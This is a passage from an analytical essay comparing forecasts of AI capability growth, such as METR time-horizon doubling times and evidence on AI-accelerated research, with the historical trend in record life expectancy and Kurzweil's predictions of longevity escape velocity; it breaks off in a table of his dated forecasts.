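For models from 2019 to early 2025, METR found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

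| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The revised figure for 2019 onward reuses the old estimates for models before 2023.) On either set of tasks, progress since 2024 has been about twice as fast as the long-run average. The speed-up looks fairly gradual in Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

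In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is about a tenfold increase each year, no faster than METR's earlier figures for models since 2024. The rate therefore rose around 2024 and 2025, but public models show no sign of a second rise in 2026, when AI was doing far more of the research.

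The first rise may have had little to do with AI helping to build AI. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. On that view, the rise was a temporary boost from scaling up a method that had started small. Growth was still tenfold a year in November, so the slowdown has yet to appear.

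Changes in the task set limit all these comparisons. METR's January revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for errors in the human task times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time as well.

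Long horizons are especially uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five, and it later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Nine months of growth at November's rate would turn 12 hours into nearly 70, but the November figure is 27 hours. The February estimate may have been too high, or an hour of the new tasks may be harder than an hour of the old ones. Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026 and decided by March that this was much too conservative. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, her original forecast now looks fairly accurate.

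Doubling the time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Growth in 2025 was also fast in the harder range, so the easier range does not fully explain it. METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

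### Whether AI already speeds up its own development

Two reports in the autumn of 2026 disagreed about whether AI progress was speeding up. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

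A month later, The News International reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are compatible if research is getting harder and the lab now needs AI's help to maintain its old pace. Kurzweil's reply to Moravec also requires these two effects to balance. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no estimate of the effect's size.

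METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found the opposite, using the company's internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress professionally, convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which matches $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027.

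Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published part relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same rate before and after. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The distinction matters because a jump raises the line once, whereas a steeper slope keeps adding to it. METR's time horizons cover public models, which may also explain why they show no second rise.

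Other measurements concern research activity or single tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably hadn't sped up as much. Staff opinion is weak evidence too. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

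A randomised pilot avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one generation of models to a later one, but the task had an obvious measure of success, which much research lacks. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

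AI agents inside the companies also perform well below what a time horizon of 27 hours would suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% reliability. Extrapolating METR's trend gives the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed, but it is still a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work.

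### How long the trend should last

Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential flattens eventually, but argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that people are too quick to predict it. For example, official forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth was about to level off, and a team at Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model scored far above it.

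For a trend that nobody understands at all, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In his example, a visitor is very unlikely to see a geyser erupt in the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but has a good chance if it last erupted ten minutes ago. Alexander dates the start of the current era of AI to 2019. As of May 2026, the rule therefore implied that the trend would last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

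The 22% comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a process lasts beyond a given age falls as a power of that age. If the trend has lasted seven years, then

$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \left(\frac{7}{7+s}\right)^{a}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $s = 2$ this is $1 - 7/9$, or 22%. But Alexander also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", and with $a = 1$ seven years is the median, while the average is infinite. An average of seven years requires $a = 2$, which makes an early end much more likely:

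| | Ends within 2 years | Within 7 years | Within 19 years (by 2045) | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 22% | 50% | 73% | infinite |
| $a = 2$ | 40% | 75% | 93% | 7 years |

The estimate depends as much on the starting date as on the exponent. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling times changed around 2024. Counting two and a half years instead of seven raises the chance that the trend ends from 22% to 44%. The rule also doesn't distinguish between ways of ending. Either an intelligence explosion or a plateau would end the exponential, so the 22% includes the chance of a speedup as well as a slowdown. And people have started to examine AI's growth because it has become spectacular, whereas the geyser's visitor arrives at a random moment.

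Most importantly, forecasters know something about AI, and Alexander himself says that a good model of the process should replace the rule. For example, spending on AI chips, one of the main inputs, can't keep growing at its recent rate for another seven years, because the world economy isn't large enough. Population is a useful precedent. By 1960 it had followed a hyperbola for about 260 years, by Yakovenko's dating, and with $a = 1$ the rule would have given that trend a 4% chance of failing within ten years. The woman in Nova Scotia who wrote to von Foerster did better because she knew something about why people had children.

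Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, do predict a slowdown. They treat the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of the technology:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}},$$

where $a_i$ is the ceiling of a wave, $m_i$ its midpoint and $w_i$ a measure of how long it lasts. They fitted this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in 2024 and a ceiling of about 1,665 systems, against 15 and 63 for the first two. It fades between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a fourth. Counts of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv gave similar dates.

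The three-wave curve fits the past far better than a single exponential does, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But it describes the number of systems and papers, so its forecast is better evidence about how large the field will get than about what AI will be able to do. Developers could release fewer systems each year while each was much more capable than the last. The ceiling is also uncertain, since the third wave had reached only about 42% of it by the end of the data. One fitted curve implausibly puts the fastest growth in papers on language processing in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

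### Harder research and more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Self-improving machines would then need ever more effort for each further gain, which is a reason to expect a slowdown. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the trend has continued only because companies kept hiring more of them.

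Machines might supply that effort more cheaply than hiring people did. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. Nobody knows whether AI research gets harder at a similar rate. If it does, progress would speed up as long as each doubling of capability added more than 15% to the effective research effort. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher and improve them all at once by switching to a better model.

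Extra researchers help less if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looks for such limits in METR's findings on Anthropic. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, so he thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would cancel out the extra labour. He still considers it plausible that a shortage will limit progress later, and says an intelligence explosion "could go either way".

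Davidson adds that people who doubt AI caused the speed-up still have to explain it. If AI added little labour, research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which is also a problem for Thorstad's argument. But that argument is about whether growth can be sustained, and one fast year at one company, with much of the evidence redacted, is a weak test of that.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

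A forecaster who starts from 27 hours in November 2026 could draw three curves:

| Growth of the time horizon | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown to the old doubling time of 196 days | 98 hours | 360 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Acceleration, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

The accelerating curve has a finite-time singularity in November 2029, but after one year it is only 1.4 times as high as the exponential. Errors in the human times could shift the horizons by much more than that, by a factor of 2.3. By 2028 the curves are far apart, but 2,700 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and METR could hardly time people on enough tasks that long, so the measure may well stop working before anyone can use it to tell which curve is right.

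A better test would track one developer's public and internal models on a fixed index of capability, along with the developer's computing power and the share of its research that AI does. If the index rose faster over several successive models while computing power grew at its old pace and AI's share increased, that would be good evidence that feedback was accelerating progress. A steady rise despite AI's growing share would suggest that AI was only offsetting the growing difficulty of research. If progress slowed while computing power and research effort kept growing as before, Thorstad would probably be right, but a slowdown that followed a cut in spending would be little evidence either way. Google's figures look most like the steady case and METR's account of Anthropic most like acceleration, although the faster period at Anthropic had lasted only about a year when METR measured it.

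## Record life expectancy since 1840

Computing power per dollar has grown roughly exponentially for decades at a time. Life expectancy never has for long, although some of Kurzweil's figures make it look that way. *The Singularity Is Near* gives these values in years:

| Cro-Magnon era | Ancient Egypt | Europe, 1400 | Europe and US, 1800 | US, 1900 | US, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 30 | 37 | 48 | 78 |

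In 2009 a supporter of the singularity cited the same figures in Singularity Weblog's *Do you want to live forever?* as evidence of change "at an accelerating pace", and counted the rise from 48 to 78 years as a doubling, although it is an increase of 63%. But the growth rate in the table does increase, from 0.05% a year between 1400 and 1800 to 0.26% in the nineteenth century and 0.48% in the twentieth.

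Kurzweil's table follows a different population in almost every column, and its early values are very uncertain. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* calls the evidence for early populations fragmentary and puts their life expectancy at around 25. A list from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations*, shows no trend from the Copper Age (28.9 years) through the Roman era (27.8) to the Middle Ages (28.7). Someone compiling such a table could get almost any slope by choosing different populations. The same list gives 41 years for England in 1841 but 26 for Liverpool in that year. Members of the British peerage in the late sixteenth century could expect about 38 years, slightly more than Kurzweil's table gives for everyone in 1800.

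### Fewer deaths in childhood

Most of the rise in the table came from fewer children dying. Suppose 30% of children die at about age one and the rest live to 60 on average. Life expectancy at birth is then about 42. If doctors prevent all the early deaths, it rises to 60, even though adults live no longer than before. That gain can happen only once, because no early deaths are left to prevent.

The Max Planck list shows little change for adults between Roman times and 1841. A Roman who reached 50 could expect about 16 more years, and so could a 50-year-old in Liverpool in 1841. Progress came even later for the very old. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) cites data for developed countries in which life expectancy at age 85 rose by only about one year between 1900 and 1960, then by almost two years towards the end of the century.

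Kurzweil now accepts that the gains have slowed. In *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible* (2024), he writes that American life expectancy rose from about 39 to 49 between 1880 and 1900, but only from 74 to 76 between 1980 and 2000. He explains that medicine first overcame infections, which come from outside the body, and then had to treat cancer, heart disease and other failures of the body itself. He expects AI to speed up progress against these diseases by turning medicine into an information technology.

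Kurzweil's 2024 book has a chapter titled "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", but his forecast for lifespan requires life expectancy to depart from its historical curve. The historical data can only show how large that departure would have to be.

### A straight line from 1840 to 2000

*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) provides a better record than Kurzweil's table because it tracks one well-defined quantity, the highest period life expectancy of women in any country each year since 1840. Period life expectancy, the measure statisticians usually report, is the average length of life if one year's death rates applied for a whole lifetime. Swedish women held the record in 1840 at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2002 at almost 85.

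The points lie close to a straight line that rises by 0.243 years, or about three months, per year. The line explains 99.2% of the variation. For men, the slope is 0.222 and the line explains 98.0%. Oeppen and Vaupel suggested that this might be "the most remarkable regularity of mass endeavor ever observed".

Record life expectancy has grown linearly, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The yearly gain of about three months was 0.54% of the record in 1840 and 0.29% in 2002. At this pace, the record would take 185 years to double from 45 to 90 and another 370 years to double again. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, whereas on the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population, each took about half as long.

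Extending the line from 2026 to 2045 therefore adds only 4.6 years to record life expectancy. Over the same 19 years, computing power per dollar would rise about 19,000-fold if it doubled every 16 months, as Kurzweil says it does. Oeppen and Vaupel expected record life expectancy to reach 100 in about six decades, and wrote that modest yearly gains "will never lead to immortality".

### The ceilings that people passed

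Oeppen and Vaupel also collected the limits on life expectancy that experts had proposed. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the American statistician Louis Dublin used the lowest death rate he thought possible at each age to calculate a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years unless scientists learned to control ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. On average, the proposed limits were exceeded five years after publication.

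Official forecasters were too cautious as well. In 1997 Japan's government forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years for men and women together in 2050, and the country is already above 84. A rival method that extrapolated the fall in Japanese death rates since 1950 gave 90.91 for 2050, with a 90% range from 87.64 to 94.18. That forecast looks too high, because reaching even the bottom of its range would now require a gain of 0.13 years per year, and Japan has gained only about 0.08 per year since 2009.

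Vaupel told the Los Angeles Times, in *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, that the increase had been "so linear it's likely to continue". That was a reasonable bet in 2002, for much the same reason Scott Alexander gives for not predicting the end of an exponential too early. But the failure of past predictions of a ceiling is evidence that experts set ceilings too low, not that the rate of increase will stay the same below a ceiling nobody has found yet.

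The line may also be less regular than it looks. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reassessment from the French demographic institute INED, finds that the pace varied with the causes of improvement, and was slower while doctors were reducing heart disease and strokes than while they were fighting infections. The line also mixes different kinds of populations, though much less than Kurzweil's table does. According to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020), non-Maori New Zealanders held the record by 1880. Leaving out the Maori raised New Zealand's figure, whereas the later Japanese figures cover the whole country.

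### The record since 2002

Japanese women have stayed at the top of the health ministry's ranking, so their figures can test the forecast directly. The table starts the line at 85 in 2002. The value for 2009 comes from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Japanese women extend life expectancy to new high*, and the value for 2025 from The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026):

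| Life expectancy of Japanese women | 2002 | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oeppen and Vaupel's slope | 85 | 86.7 | 90.6 |
| Actual | almost 85 | almost 86.5 | 87.33 |

The forecast was nearly right for seven years. Over the next sixteen years, Japanese women's life expectancy rose by less than a year, and it is now at the level the line reaches in about 2012. The ministry doesn't count Hong Kong as a country in its ranking, but people there live even longer than in Japan, so including it would close part of the gap.

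Covid-19 explains some of the shortfall. Life expectancy in Japan fell in 2021 and 2022 and recovered in 2023, as Jiji Press reports in *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*. It stalled in 2024, when women's life expectancy fell by 0.01 years to 87.13 and men's stayed at 81.09, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024*. In 2025 women gained 0.20 years and men 0.25, which is about the old pace, but one good year after a bad stretch isn't much evidence that the old trend has returned.

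Men's record life expectancy has stayed closer to its trend line than women's has. Oeppen and Vaupel put the gap between the women's and men's records at six years, which implies a men's record of roughly 79 years in 2002. The Star reports a life expectancy of 82.52 years for Swedish men, who held the record in 2025. The men's record therefore rose by about 0.15 years per year, compared with 0.222 on the trend line.

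### Why a saved life now adds fewer years

Some slowdown follows from arithmetic. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, so the death rate at age $x$ is roughly

$$m(x) = m_0 \cdot 2^{x/8}.$$

If medicine halves the death rate at every age, then $\tfrac{1}{2}m(x) = m(x-8)$. A 70-year-old now has the risk that a 62-year-old used to have, and people live about eight years longer. More generally, cutting all death rates by a fraction $c$ adds $8\log_2\frac{1}{1-c}$ years:

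| Cut in death rates at every age | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years added | 1.2 | 3.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |

The Star reports that a girl born in Japan in 2025 has a 39.7% chance of dying of cancer, heart disease or stroke. If cures for all three removed that share of deaths at every age, her life expectancy would rise by only about 5.8 years, because most of the people saved would soon die of something else. On the trend since 1840, record life expectancy rises by that much in 24 years.

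In the earlier example, where 30% of children die, a 10% cut in death rates at every age adds about 2.4 years to life expectancy, twice as much as in the table. The gain is larger because each child saved lives about 60 more years. The same percentage cut therefore adds fewer years as childhood deaths disappear.

Once nearly all deaths occur in old age, however, each further 10% cut in death rates keeps adding 1.2 years to life expectancy. If death rates fall by the same percentage every year, which is exponential progress, life expectancy rises in a straight line, so a linear rise doesn't prove that medicine is progressing slowly. Keeping up the old pace of 0.243 years per year would take a fall in death rates of about 2.1% a year at every age. This arithmetic explains why the rise might slow, but it doesn't imply a ceiling.

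For life expectancy itself to grow exponentially, as Kurzweil's argument requires, death rates would have to fall by an ever larger percentage. Kurzweil points to genome sequencing, whose cost fell from about $50 million per genome in 2003 to as little as $399 in early 2023. If death rates had halved as often as that cost did, life expectancy would have risen by more than 130 years, but for Japanese women it rose by about two. The treatments may be late, as Kurzweil thinks, but for twenty years the exponential fall in sequencing cost had no visible effect on how long people lived.

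### The study of the longest-lived countries

In 2024 Olshansky, now at the University of Illinois Chicago, revisited his 1990 forecast. He and his colleagues used death rates from 1990 to 2019, before the pandemic, for the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, Hong Kong and the United States. According to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, the longest-lived populations gained an average of 6.5 years of life expectancy.

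That works out at 0.22 years per year, close to the slope of the old line. But the rise slowed within the period, from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*. South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions because they made much of their progress only in the past 25 years, Olshansky says in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Choosing countries for their high life expectancy in 2019 favours those that had recently improved quickly, which makes the slowdown in most of them stronger evidence.

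The researchers were testing for "radical life extension", a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade. The trend in record life expectancy since 1840 is a rise of only 2.4 years per decade, so a country could match it exactly and still fall below the researchers' threshold. A rise of 1.5 years per decade is below both the threshold and the trend.

Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports estimates that 5.3% of women and 1.8% of men born recently in the populations studied will reach 100. In Hong Kong, the estimates are 12.8% and 4.4%. Preventing every death before age 50 would add at most a year and a half to life expectancy, since so few people now die that young.

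Their result for women is hard to accept as reported. Healio says death rates at every age would have to fall by 20.3% for women's life expectancy to rise from 88 to 89 years. That would make sense only if the risk of dying doubled about every three years of age, far faster than it does. For men to go from 82 to 83, the required fall is 9.5%, close to the 8.3% that the formula above gives for one extra year. The women's figure probably depends on some further assumption, and without it the case that women are close to a limit looks weaker.

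Olshansky says the new data confirm his 1990 paper, which Oeppen and Vaupel list among the predicted limits that were later exceeded. The two assessments use different measures. Olshansky thought it highly unlikely that average life expectancy would exceed 85, and Japan's, for men and women combined, is still slightly below that. Oeppen and Vaupel looked at 50-year-old women in the leading country, whose life expectancy passed his limit for that age within six years. His forecast that gains would slow has held up much better than that limit.

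Olshansky himself calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and says treatments that slow ageing might break it. The biologist William Mair, interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, agrees and adds that we can't predict from past data whether anyone will break it.

### Whether the leaders are slowing too

Oeppen and Vaupel had already argued that life expectancy seems to level off in individual countries because laggards finish catching up and leaders fall behind, while the highest life expectancy in any country keeps rising. If so, a slowdown in one country is weak evidence about how high life expectancy can go.

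Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked for the leaders within countries. They divided 13 Western European countries, with about 400 million people, into 450 regions and measured the yearly gain in life expectancy, in days:

| Days gained per year | 1992–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, highest region | 56 | 45 | 48 |
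| Women, top tenth of regions | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, bottom tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |
| Men, highest region | 64 | 85 | 96 |
| Men, top tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |

The slowdown was worst in the regions with the lowest life expectancy. Bonnet and colleagues link it to death rates between ages 55 and 74, which rose in large parts of Western Europe, especially in Germany and France. They describe gains in the regions with the highest life expectancy as remarkably stable and conclude that human lives can still get longer.

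For men, this is good support for the optimists. The old line rises by 81 days a year, and the highest regional life expectancy rose by 96 days a year in the 2010s. Some of that gain may reflect who moves to the record-holding regions, which include the Swiss canton of Zug and the western part of inner London. For women, the old line rises by 89 days a year, and even the highest regional life expectancy rose by only about half that in every decade. Women's gains there were fairly stable, but the rise had already slowed before the data begin.

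### People born in the same year

Period life expectancy is calculated from the death rates of a single year, but no actual group of people lives its whole life under those rates. A girl born in 1940 faced that year's death rates as a baby and those of 2025 at age 85. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in the same year. It measures more directly how long people live, but nobody can observe it until nearly everyone in the cohort has died.

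Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six forecasting methods to complete the mortality records of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, cohort life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods instead forecast gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and no cohort born up to 2000 reaches an average of 100.

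These forecasts are not directly comparable to the old slope of 0.243, because they measure cohort rather than period life expectancy. When death rates keep falling, a cohort keeps benefiting throughout its life. If the ages at which people die rise by 0.243 years per calendar year, cohort life expectancy rises by $0.243/(1-0.243)$, or 0.32 years per birth year. The forecasts of 0.22 to 0.29 therefore correspond to a period slope of 0.18 to 0.22, somewhat below the old slope.

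The slowdown comes mainly from smaller gains at young ages. In Switzerland, which often leads in these forecasts, smaller gains before age five account for 54% of the slowdown, and those from ages five to twenty account for another 16%. Everyone in the study has already passed those ages, so these parts of the result don't depend on any forecast.

The forecasts for later ages are less certain. Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods with a hindcast, forecasting how long people born from 1919 to 1938 would live and comparing the results with what happened. One standard method, Lee–Carter, was wrong by 2.4 years on average, mostly because it forecast lives that were too short. Errors of that size could account for 79% of the difference between its new forecast and the old trend. The most accurate method was wrong by only 0.36 years, which could account for 13% of the difference. The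 two most accurate methods also forecast the fastest gains for later cohorts, 0.28 and 0.29 years, so the milder estimates of the slowdown deserve more weight.

Other demographers still expect the steady rise to continue. Andrade and colleagues cite Vaupel and his co-authors in a 2021 paper, and Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis in 2024. To test whether faster medical progress could sustain the rise, Andrade's team doubled the forecast rate at which Swiss death rates fall. The average gain in life expectancy rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the Swiss gain of 0.52 for people born between 1900 and 1938.

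Kurzweil, however, expects far more than a doubling. Someone born in 1980 will turn 65 in 2045, and someone born in 2000 will turn 45, so most deaths in these cohorts should occur after the date he gives for the Singularity. The forecasts for those years can't refute him, because they assume that death rates will keep falling much as they have before, which he denies. But the trend in life expectancy points to a few more years at most by 2045, so anyone who expects medicine to outpace ageing has to argue from particular treatments.

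## Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects medicine to start outpacing ageing in about 2032, which would be a departure from the nearly linear rise in record life expectancy since 1840. He bases this prediction on a different trend, the falling cost of computation.

### What has to happen each year

Longevity escape velocity is the state in which medicine adds at least one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Life expectancy at birth is a different measure, and it can rise this quickly without any progress against ageing. In the United States, it rose by 1.1 years in 2022 as Covid deaths fell.

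The idea comes from the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, whose *Escape Velocity* (2004) compares ageing to falling off a cliff and medicine to a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to overcome gravity. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age. If death rates at every age also fell by 10% a year, people's risk would stop rising as they got older. De Grey called this "actuarial escape velocity" and complained that writers on longer lives had not considered what happens if death rates fall by more than 2% a year.

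If the risk of dying doubles every eight years of age, death rates must fall by 8.3% a year to offset a year of aging. A 60-year-old woman in a population with the life expectancy of Japanese women, 87.33 years, would then have about a 0.5% risk of dying within a year and an average of 29.4 years left. If death rates don't change, she will have 28.6 years left at 61. (She loses slightly less than a full year because she has survived a year in which some others died.) For her to still have 29.4 years left, remaining life expectancy at 61 must be about 0.86 years, or roughly ten months, higher in next year's life table than in this year's.

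Japanese women's life expectancy at birth rose by only about 0.05 years (19 days) per year between 2009 and 2025. The gain at age 60 can't have been much larger unless death rates among younger women rose. Progress would therefore have to be about 16 times as fast for the 60-year-old to reach escape velocity. Even in 2025, a good year, the gain at birth was less than a quarter of the gain required.

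The next table shows how many years she has left on average if death rates at every age fall by the same percentage each year for the rest of her life. A fall of 2.1% a year would keep life expectancy rising at its old pace.

| Yearly fall in death rates | 0% | 2.1% | 5% | 7% | 8.3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average years left at 60 | 29 | 35 | 51 | 83 | 219 | infinite |

Most of the benefit occurs near the threshold. At 10%, her risk shrinks so quickly that the formula gives her a 78% chance of never dying. That result is absurd, since medicine won't abolish accidents, but the calculation explains de Grey's remark that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

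People would still die if medicine advanced at exactly escape velocity. With a constant annual risk of death of about 0.5%, half of today's 60-year-olds would be dead in 152 years and about 10% would live another 500. Progress would also have to continue at that pace. If medicine reached escape velocity for one year and then stalled, the woman would gain ten months.

De Grey plans to repair seven categories of damage that build up in the body. He estimates that a first generation of treatments that added 30% to healthy life would give people about 20 more years to wait for the second. In Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, he compares this to aviation, where the first aeroplane was very hard to build but better ones reliably followed. Aviation is a mixed precedent, because airliners became faster until Concorde and now fly more slowly. The second generation of treatments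 would also have to deal with causes of death at ages that few or no people have reached before.

De Grey thought effective treatments for humans were at least 25 years away and possibly 100. He was more optimistic about mice, and expected that researchers with about $100 million a year would have a good chance within ten years of tripling the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their lives. Nobody had done so by 2014, though his programme never had that much funding.

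### Kurzweil's dates

In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil calls the growing human lifespan "another one of those exponential trends". He writes that it grew by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth and almost half a year each year by 2001. He predicts that it will grow by more than a year each year "within ten years". That would take only one more doubling, and he puts the doubling time for technical progress in general at ten years.

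The historical figures behind this forecast don't match his later ones. The life expectancies in his 2005 book imply gains of about six weeks a year in the nineteenth century and three and a half months a year in the twentieth.

Kurzweil has since given several other dates. In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects machines to match human intelligence within 25 years, and nanorobots in the body to provide "vastly extended longevity". In *The near-term inevitability of radical life extension and expansion*, Kurzweil (2006) called radical life extension "only a couple of decades away". In *The Playboy interview* (Hochman, 2016), he said that medicine would reach escape velocity around 2029, specifying that he meant remaining life expectancy. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, quotes him repeating the 2029 date at the South by Southwest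 festival in 2024, this time for people who are "diligent". He is vaguer in the introduction to his 2024 book, where he says that biotechnology will "meaningfully extend people's healthy lives" during the coming decade.

In October 2025 the date became "roughly 2032", in a lecture reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, report the same year. The table compares these forecasts with gains in women's life expectancy at birth, using the record trend for 2001 and Japan after that:

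| Year of statement | Forecast | Yearly gain around that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Escape velocity by 2011 | 0.24 years | Missed |
| 2005 | Nanorobots extend life, from about 2030 | 0.2 years | Open |
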